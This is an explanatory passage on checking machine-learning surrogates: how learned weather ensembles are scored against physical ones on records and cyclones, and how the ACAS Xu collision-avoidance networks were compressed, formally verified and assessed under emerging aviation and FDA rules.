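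The formula is slightly unfair to small ensembles because the double sum compares each member with itself. A "fair" version corrects this by dividing by 2*M*(*M* − 1) instead of 2*M*², but with two members its score is zero whenever the observed value lies between them, even if they are 50 degrees apart. Lang and colleagues therefore train on a mix of 95% fair score and 5% ordinary score, which keeps a small penalty on the gap.

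CRPS combines accuracy and calibration in one number. To examine calibration separately, forecasters use the spread-skill ratio:

$$\text{ratio}=\sqrt{\frac{M+1}{M}}\times\frac{\text{spread}}{\text{error of the ensemble mean}}$$

The spread is the typical standard deviation of the members, and the error is a root mean square over many forecasts. The square root corrects for ensemble size and is about 1.01 for 50 members. With a spread of 1.2 degrees and a typical error of 1.5 degrees, the ratio is 0.8, which means the ensemble is overconfident. If the errors are normally distributed, intervals meant to contain 95% of outcomes would contain about 88%. A ratio above 1 indicates too much spread.

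A spread-to-error ratio of 1 does not prove that an ensemble is reliable. If the spread is 2 and the error 1 on calm days, and the spread is 1 and the error 2 on an equal number of stormy days, the overall ratio is 1 even though the spread is too large on calm days and too small on stormy ones.

### Results against the physical ensemble

Price and colleagues trained GenCast on weather from 1979 to 2018 and tested it on 2019. Its CRPS was significantly better than the physical ensemble's for 97.4% of the 1,320 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time (how far ahead the forecast is) that they compared. GenCast's largest gains, between 10% and 30%, were often in the first three to five days, for surface conditions and for temperature and humidity low in the atmosphere. Its spread-skill ratio was usually close to 1.

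Price and colleagues scored GenCast against ERA5 and the physical ensemble against the operational analysis, ECMWF's best estimate of the weather at each moment, so the two systems did not face exactly the same test. This is common practice because each system starts from its own reference data. They also point out that treating a single analysis as the truth favours overconfident forecasts at short lead times.

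ECMWF began running AIFS ENS operationally, alongside its physical ensemble, on 1 July 2025. In *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, Lang and Magnusson (2025) compare the two on forecasts that started between March 2024 and March 2025, after the training data ended. AIFS ENS improved CRPS and related scores by up to 25%, and its forecasts were better for most conditions above the surface. When checked against weather station measurements, its forecasts of temperature two metres above the ground were better at all lead times up to 15 days, and its daily rainfall forecasts were better for the first half of that period. Its forecasts were worse for wind speed ten metres above the ground and for temperature at the 100 hPa level, high in the atmosphere.

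AIFS ENS also has too much spread for a range of variables above the surface. Lang and Magnusson think this is because it uses the physical ensemble's starting variations. ECMWF added singular vectors to those variations to make the physical ensemble reliable, but AIFS ENS makes smaller errors and so needs less spread. If the same variations gave both systems a spread of 1.5 degrees, and the typical error were 1.5 degrees in the physical ensemble but 1.2 in AIFS ENS, the ratio of spread to error would rise from 1 to 1.25. ECMWF can correct this by reducing the variations, and Lang and colleagues report that this improved reliability in early tests.

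### Cyclones left out of the training data

Prediction intervals for engineering data lost much of their coverage outside the training conditions. Good average scores could hide the same weakness in weather models, because extremes make up so little of the data.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested this by controlling the training data. A gray swan is a physically possible event so rare that the historical record does not contain one. They trained five versions of the learned model FourCastNet on weather from 1979 to 2015, and from one version's training set they removed all the data containing cyclones of Category 3 to 5, the three strongest classes. They tested the models on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

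All versions were about equally accurate for global weather, but the one trained without any strong cyclones could not forecast the Category 5 storms accurately. Average scores alone would not have revealed this failure. When the team removed strong cyclones from only one ocean basin, the model retained some skill there, so it had learned something from strong storms elsewhere. The experiment used one model that gives a single forecast, so it does not show how the error bars of a learned ensemble would behave.

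### A dispute about records

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared learned models with HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physical forecast, on real heat, cold and wind records. The learned models underestimated how often records occur and how extreme they are, particularly for heat. When the study appeared in a journal in 2026, co-author Sebastian Engelke said that physical models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events, according to a press release from KIT (2026), a German university.

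The learned models in this study give single forecasts. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes* that this makes the comparison unfair. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is normally distributed with a mean of 35 degrees and a standard deviation of 2, and the record is 38. The chance of a record is then about 7%. A model trained to minimise squared error would forecast 35 every time this situation arose, so it would never forecast a record. A single run of a physical model gives one possible outcome, which would sometimes exceed 38, but neither forecast gives the probability of a record.

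Checking forecasts only on days that broke heat records also unfairly favours models that predict temperatures that are too high. A model that added two degrees to every temperature forecast would tend to look better on those days.

Wessel and colleagues therefore compared how well whole ensembles forecast record heat over land in 2022. They counted a record whenever the temperature exceeded the 1979–2017 maximum for that place, month and hour. They scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the record was broken, 0 if not). The comparison included the operational version of GenCast and FGN, a newer Google DeepMind model that, like AIFS ENS, learns by minimising CRPS. It also included a version of the physical ensemble statistically corrected for past errors, because weather services commonly make such corrections.

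| Ensemble | Brier score, improvement on the physical ensemble three days ahead | Records observed for each one forecast, three days ahead | Records hotter than every member, up to five days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | – | 1.48 | 39–45% |
| Physical, corrected | 14% | 0.72 | 9–16% |
| GenCast | 21% | About 0.95 | 11–21% |
| FGN | 24% | About 0.97 | 9–17% |

Records were broken almost one and a half times as often as the physical ensemble's probabilities implied. The ensemble's spread-skill ratio for temperature was only 0.65 to 0.7 at short lead times and about 0.88 after five days. The corrected ensemble missed as few records as the learned models, but only by forecasting about 39% more records than occurred, whereas the learned models did not exaggerate the risk.

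This is a strong reply to a slightly different question, because the networks may not have had to extrapolate very far. An unusually warm January night can count as a record, and a temperature that is unprecedented in London may have occurred before in Madrid. Wessel and colleagues accept that their results do not rule out problems with extrapolation. The study also covers only one year and one variable, and ECMWF has since increased the resolution of its physical ensemble.

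### When the reference data disagree

The ranking also depends on which data set is treated as the truth. ERA5 contained 622,799 record cases in 2022 and ECMWF's operational analysis contained 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both. When Wessel and colleagues scored the forecasts against the operational analysis, which the learned models had been trained on, those models did better everywhere. When they used ERA5, the physical ensemble had a better Brier score for records at midnight UTC, while the learned models had a better one at noon.

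They then checked the forecasts against readings from 5,778 weather stations, which none of the networks had trained on directly. FGN's Brier score for records was 10% better than the physical ensemble's three days ahead and 19% better at three and a half days. GenCast's was 7% better and 16% better at the same lead times. This supports the main result, but the gains are smaller than in the table. About half of the station records were hotter than every member of the learned ensembles. A forecast for a grid cell more than 20 kilometres across cannot capture everything that affects a single thermometer.

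### Better cyclone tracks, but weak winds

Researchers have also tested the newer ensembles on cyclones that occurred after their training. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), a team that includes researchers at the insurer AXA, tested GenCast and FGN on 53 storms from 2025. They turned the positions forecast by each ensemble's members into a probability map and checked how much probability lay around the storm's real position. Of the 41 storms they could score this way, FGN did better than the physical ensemble on about 90%, and GenCast did so on 78%. On geometric average, FGN gave the real position about 2.5 times the probability density that the physical ensemble did.

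Both learned models, however, underestimated the strongest winds at short and medium lead times, whereas the physical ensemble stayed within 10% of the operational analysis on average. Checks on the spread of the members also found calibration errors. ERA5 underestimates cyclone winds, and the learned models' wind speeds stayed close to ERA5's even after further training on the operational analysis. The cause is not certain, but the models may have inherited ERA5's weak winds, as any surrogate can inherit the errors of its simulator.

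Learned ensembles do not always forecast cyclone tracks better than physical ones either. Chalumeau and colleagues cite another 2026 benchmark, TCBench, in which an American physical ensemble beat the learned ensembles it was compared with, although TCBench used different models, seasons and scores.

A later system, WeatherNext Cyclones, learns from a database of historical cyclones as well as from global weather data. Its developers report in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* that its forecasts of track, intensity and size for storms from 2023 to 2025 were as accurate as forecasts that leading operational models made at least a day later. It can also produce ensembles of up to 1,000 members. An outcome with a probability of 0.5% has a 22% chance of appearing in at least one of 50 members, compared with more than 99% for 1,000 members. More members help only if the model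 can produce the outcome at all, which the cyclone experiment with FourCastNet called into question.

### Why checking is possible here

Weather forecasting has several advantages that most uses of surrogates lack. Research teams train on the same decades of global data, so two models can differ in design but not in training data. The teams also agree on how to score an ensemble. Google DeepMind and ECMWF publish essentially the same formula for CRPS, so forecasters can compare their results directly.

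Observing networks already record the weather every day for other purposes, and forecasts can be checked against those records. ECMWF's year of tests contained 731 starting times, two a day, each with forecasts up to 15 days ahead. These tests are not fully independent, but there are many more of them than the seven runs in NVIDIA's final crash test. An engineer usually has to run another slow simulation for each additional check.

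The baseline is also strong. ECMWF has run ensembles for about three decades, so a new ensemble has to beat a forecast that weather services already rely on to be called better. This makes it harder to use the weak baselines that were so common in research on fluid equations. ECMWF compares its learned ensemble with its physical one, and it published the results for wind, where the learned ensemble did worse.

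Routine checks can also catch a change in reliability. According to feedback printed in ECMWF's newsletter, the physical ensemble's forecasts of cyclone positions had gone from having too little spread to too much, even as its three-day position errors fell to their lowest level so far.

Public archives of past forecasts let outsiders repeat the tests. Chalumeau and colleagues downloaded the 2025 forecasts for FGN and GenCast, and Wessel and colleagues also used archived forecasts, so neither team had to rely on examples chosen by the developers. But Zhang told Physics World that technology companies have not made some of the newest models public. Rare events also remain slow to test, even with daily outcomes, since a year of cyclones gave Chalumeau and colleagues only 41 storms to score.

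## Collision-avoidance networks and the rules for approving surrogates

Engineers cannot wait for collisions to find out whether an aircraft collision-avoidance system works, so they have to gather most of the evidence before it enters service. ACAS Xu, the version of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X for unmanned aircraft, became a standard test case after researchers approximated its large decision table with small neural networks. These surrogates are small enough for software to prove some facts about their behaviour.

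### A two-gigabyte table in 2.4 megabytes

ACAS Xu advises an aircraft to turn left or right, at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second, or reports that it is clear of conflict. The table scores each of these five advisories in every situation. Seven inputs describe the situation: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle to it, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory.

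*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) explains why the table needed compressing. The full version took hundreds of gigabytes. Removing situations where the scores changed smoothly made it 180 times smaller, but the remaining 120 million situations, with five scores each, still took more than 2 gigabytes. That is too much for existing certified avionics, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive. The paper estimates that anything below 120 megabytes would fit.

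Their first network had about 600,000 parameters and took 2.4 megabytes. Training with ordinary mean squared error preserved only 72% to 74% of the table's turning advisories, because the two best actions often have nearly equal scores and a small error can reverse their order. The team therefore penalised errors more heavily if they lowered the best action's score or raised another's, which preserved 90% to 94%. The network's action differed from the table's in 2.02% of all situations in the table, compared with more than 6% for a decision tree of up to 100 megabytes.

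The network took 50 times as long to run as the table lookup. The team replaced it with 45 smaller networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory and the time until loss of vertical separation. Each takes the other five quantities as inputs and has about 11,000 parameters. Together they need about as much storage as the single network, and they run slightly faster than the table lookup. The team then simulated ten million encounters with varied flight paths and sensor noise.

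| System | Near mid-air collisions per ten million encounters | Probability of reversing a turn |
|---|---|---|
| Table | 1,472 | 2.7% |
| 45 networks, first version | 1,846 | 4.8% |
| After removing a jump in the scores | 1,564 | 4.4% |
| After also training on the final advisories | 1,451 | 3.1% |

The first version gave advisories that looked close to the table's when plotted, but it had 25% more near collisions. Part of the problem was a penalty that made the scores jump sharply between neighbouring situations, because small networks reproduce such jumps badly. The team removed the penalty from the training data and had the software add it back afterwards. They also trained the networks to match the choices the table gives once the software has made its last adjustments to the scores.

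The final networks had 21 fewer near collisions than the table. If all encounters have equal weight and the two systems fail in different encounters, the standard error of that difference is about 54. This is good evidence that the networks are about as safe as the table in these simulations, but not that they are safer.

### Proving a property over a whole region

Even ten million encounters are only a finite sample of possible situations. In formal verification, an engineer defines a region of inputs and a property that should hold throughout it, such as "if the intruder is close and directly ahead, the network never reports clear of conflict". A program called a verifier then searches for an input that violates the property. It proves that there is none, finds a counterexample, or runs out of time. A proof covers every input in the region, however rare, whereas conformal prediction's coverage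 guarantee allows a set share of misses.

A simple method is interval arithmetic, which tracks the lowest and highest possible value at each step of a calculation. It can give very loose bounds. Suppose *x* is between 0.4 and 0.6 and the calculation is *x* − *x*. Interval arithmetic treats the two terms as unrelated, so it subtracts the highest value from the lowest and the lowest from the highest:

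$$[0.4,\,0.6]-[0.4,\,0.6]=[0.4-0.6,\;0.6-0.4]=[-0.2,\,0.2]$$

The answer is always 0. If the engineer wants to prove that the result never exceeds 0.1, these bounds can't do it, even though the property is true. Bounds become loose in the same way in a network whenever two nodes depend on the same input, and the looseness can build up from layer to layer.

One remedy is to divide the region. When *x* is between 0.4 and 0.5, or between 0.5 and 0.6, the bounds are −0.1 and 0.1, which is enough for the proof. Another remedy is to track how each quantity depends on the inputs, so that *x* − *x* cancels exactly.

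The ACAS Xu networks are hard to verify because they are not linear. Each hidden node adds up weighted values from the previous layer and replaces a negative total with zero (a ReLU). Once the signs of these totals are fixed, what remains is a set of linear equations and inequalities, which standard software solves quickly. But each network has 300 such nodes, so trying every combination of signs could mean solving 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, separate problems.

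In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) avoid most of these case splits by extending the simplex method, a standard procedure for systems of linear inequalities. Their program stores two values for each node, one before the ReLU and one after, and lets them be temporarily inconsistent while it searches for a counterexample. It repairs the inconsistencies one at a time. If it has to repair the same node five times, it splits the problem into two cases, one where the node is zero and one where it is not. After it had split on about 10% of the nodes, the bounds often determined which case applied to all the others.

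On eight simple test problems, Reluplex found every answer within 93 seconds. The best of five existing solvers solved three of the problems, with a limit of four hours for each.

### What Reluplex proved and refuted

Katz and colleagues then tested ten properties on an early set of 45 ACAS Xu networks. Some properties applied to nearly all the networks and others to only one.

| Property | Result |
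|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" scores better than a set threshold | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst action | Proved for 1 network, refuted for 35 |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the network never reports clear of conflict (two versions) | Both proved for 42 networks |
| Six rules about consistent advice in particular situations, each for one network | 4 proved, 1 refuted, 1 without an answer |

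In total, Reluplex gave 130 proofs and 36 counterexamples, and failed to finish five times. The completed searches took about ten days of computing.

The 35 refutations in the second row came from a fault in the property. The networks are biased towards repeating their previous advisory, so they may advise a turn even when the intruder is far away. The team judged this acceptable. The other refutation was a real error. With a large vertical separation and a previous advisory of "weak left", the network should either repeat that advisory or output "clear of conflict". Reluplex found an input for which the network did neither, contrary to the table. Simulations had already revealed the discrepancy, and the team planned to retrain the network.

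Katz and colleagues also tested whether small changes to the inputs could change one network's advice. They took five situations and let every input, scaled to a range of about 1, vary by up to a fixed amount. In three, the advice stayed the same for variations of up to 0.1. In the other two, it stayed the same for variations of up to 0.025 but could change when the limit was 0.05.

### How large a network can a verifier handle?

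Proof time depends on the size of the region as well as the size of the network. In one of the five situations, Reluplex needed 6 seconds to prove that a network's advice was stable within 0.01, and more than four hours to prove that the same network's advice was stable within 0.1.

Verifiers have improved a great deal since then, partly because researchers now compare them every year. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, encloses each ReLU between straight lines. If a node's total *z* is between −1 and 1, for example, then

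$$\alpha z\;\le\;\max(0,z)\;\le\;\frac{z+1}{2}$$

for any *α* between 0 and 1. Because the bounds are linear, the verifier can carry them through the whole network without forgetting how the nodes are related. It adjusts *α* to make the final bounds as tight as possible and divides the problem into cases if they are still too loose. Graphics chips can do this for many cases at once.

The ACAS Xu networks are still among the benchmarks, but they are now small by comparison. One entrant, a tool named ACT, also attempted VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, roughly 10,000 times as many as one ACAS Xu network. A tool may attempt a benchmark without reaching an answer, and a typical property for an image classifier covers only slight changes to a single picture. Proving a property for every flight situation in a large part of the sky is a different kind of task, even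 with a much smaller network. Ladner and colleagues still describe neural network verification as an open problem.

The competition's benchmarks are also a selective sample. Entrants vote on which ones count towards the main ranking, so the main track leans towards problems that their tools can attempt. Each benchmark has a total time limit of six hours, far less time than a manufacturer might spend on an aircraft.

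### Rounding errors in a proof

Most verifiers are designed for exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. In 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 1 if the computer subtracts first, but 0 if it adds the 1 first, because it cannot store 100,000,001 exactly. Two programs can therefore run the same network on the same input and get slightly different scores. The verifier's own calculations also contain rounding errors.

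Reluplex used rounded arithmetic because exact arithmetic is at least ten times slower. It measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that these checks increase confidence in the results but do not guarantee them. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021), Kai Jia and Martin Rinard searched for failures caused by rounding and found inputs that contradicted a verifier's claims of robustness.

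The 2026 competition changed its rules because of this problem. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that only approximately satisfied the stated conditions, so one tool could correctly prove that a property held while another received credit for a counterexample just outside the permitted region. Now the input must meet the conditions exactly. If the network's output misses them by no more than 0.0001, the tool receives full points, but the organisers do not use the result to penalise tools that reported the opposite. They run every counterexample on a fixed version of the software and acknowledge that another version could produce a different result in borderline cases.

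A tool loses 150 points for a wrong answer and gains 10 for a correct one, so its developers have good reason to be careful. But the organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance, so a false proof loses points only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. An error shared by all the tools would go unnoticed.

An engineer can reduce the risk by proving that the best action leads by more than rounding could erase. If rounding could shift each score by up to 0.0001, an action proven to lead by more than 0.0002 would still rank first on the aircraft's computer. To find how large the shift could be, the engineer needs to know exactly how that computer does the arithmetic.

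### What remains unproved

A network could satisfy a property such as "never report clear of conflict with an intruder directly ahead" and still advise a left turn where the table advises a right one, so the property does not establish fidelity to the table. An engineer could write a separate property for every cell of the table, but some disagreement at the edges is unavoidable because the table's scores jump from one cell to the next, while a network's scores are continuous. Disagreement is not always harmful. In one simulated encounter, the networks of Julian and colleagues issued an alert seven seconds before the table did and avoided a near collision.

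The table at least provides exact values for comparison. A surrogate for car aerodynamics has no equivalent, because the verifier would need the solver's answer for every possible shape. Engineers can still verify simpler properties, such as predicted drag staying within a plausible range, but such a proof is weak evidence of accuracy.

Sensor error is a further gap, even for properties that Reluplex proved. ACAS Xu does not know the intruder's exact position, so it considers several possible situations, weights them by probability and adds up the scores. Suppose two situations are equally likely and the highest score is best:

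| Action | Score in situation 1 | Score in situation 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Turn right | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Clear of conflict | 9 | 9 | 9 |

In both situations, the complete system issues "clear of conflict" even though the network does not select it. A proof about what the network selects for each input may therefore not hold for the advice the aircraft receives. The software also adjusts the scores afterwards, which causes the same problem.

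The largest omission is that Reluplex checked one advisory at a time, whereas avoiding a collision takes a sequence of them. If the system advised a left turn in one second and a right turn in the next, each advisory could be defensible on its own while the aircraft continued almost straight towards the intruder. Closed-loop verification covers the whole sequence by combining the network with a model of how both aircraft move.

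Attempts to prove collision-avoidance networks safe have had mixed results. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) proved that networks modelled on ACAS X were safe if the aircraft's movements stayed within certain limits. When they relaxed those limits, they found potentially unsafe encounters. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) found encounters that ended in collisions even when they assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to every advisory and an intruder flying in a straight line. Researchers had used these early ACAS Xu networks for years as a test case for proofs about single advisories.

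### What approval bodies ask for

Julian and colleagues noted in 2018 that no certified safety-critical avionics had yet used neural networks. Regulators and standards bodies have since been working out what evidence to require. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA, 2026) describes an approach based on the risk of each use. Under this approach, a developer should define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that the training data represent them, test performance and robustness under those conditions, and monitor the system after it enters service.

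In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the EU's AI Act. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA (2026) also invited comments until 12 August 2026 on the third issue of a concept paper, which extends its guidance to systems that operate with little or no human intervention. These would probably include an unmanned aircraft that followed ACAS Xu's advice automatically.

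These requirements may be hard to meet. A report for an EASA research project on approving machine learning notes that several areas of the earlier guidance still needed research into efficient and practicable ways to comply. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025), a preprint, argues that developers have no further guidance on how to define the operating conditions. Without that definition, an engineer cannot decide which region a proof should cover or where to test a prediction interval.

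The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE jointly concluded that existing aviation standards were inadequate for certifying AI, according to Warwick's *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI*. Their replacement standard is called both ARP6983 and ED-324. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) calls it a "process standard", which suggests that it will specify how to develop and check a system rather than set a maximum error. Slides from SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026, while EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gave 31 December 2026.

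Outside aviation, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has set out seven steps for establishing that a model is credible, in draft guidance on AI that supports decisions about drugs, according to Citeline's *Artificial Intelligence*. A company defines the question and the model's role in answering it, then assesses the risk based on how much the decision depends on the model and how serious a mistake would be. It plans the tests, runs them, documents the results and decides whether the model is adequate. For medical devices, the FDA (2025) was still asking the public how to measure AI's performance in real use, with comments due by 1 December 2025.

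Two other efforts deal more directly with the methods. The engineering society ASME has a subcommittee, VVUQ 70, on verification, validation and uncertainty quantification for machine learning. The international series ISO/IEC 24029 covers the robustness of neural networks, and its second part explains how to use formal methods such as those tested on ACAS Xu.

| Document | Status | Binding? | Numerical test for uncertainty? |
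|---|---|---|---|
| EASA specifications on trustworthiness | Proposed in November 2025 | Not as a proposal | None in EASA's 2026 summary |
| EASA concept paper, third issue | Draft, comments closed in August 2026 | No, it is guidance | None in EASA's 2026 summary |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft in 2025, with publication planned for 2026 | Only if a regulator or contract requires it | None in the public announcements |
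| FDA seven-step framework | Draft issued in January 2025 | No, it is guidance | No general threshold |
| ASME VVUQ 70 | Committee work | No | No published test |
| ISO/IEC 24029 | Part 1 published in 2021, part 2 in 2023 | Only if a regulator or contract requires it | No general threshold |

### Why there is no single pass mark

A universal threshold would be hard to justify, because the evidence a surrogate needs depends on its use. EASA requires formal qualification for software tools whose output people rely on for safety without an independent check, but may not require it if someone independently checks everything the tool produces. By that rule, a surrogate that proposes wing shapes for full simulation could avoid most of the qualification process, but one that replaces the final simulation could not.

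Testing alone also cannot show that the most dangerous failures are rare enough. Regulators of large aircraft usually expect a catastrophic failure to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about three billion flight hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years for a single aircraft. Most of the assurance has to come from rules about how engineers develop a system, together with proofs and simulations.

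These arguments do not rule out a numerical test for each application. A regulator could require the developer to state a coverage target in advance, justify it in the safety assessment, and report the coverage measured across the declared operating conditions. EASA already asks for evidence of performance in those conditions. The target would let the regulator reject a surrogate whose error bars were too narrow, even if the developer had followed every step of the process.
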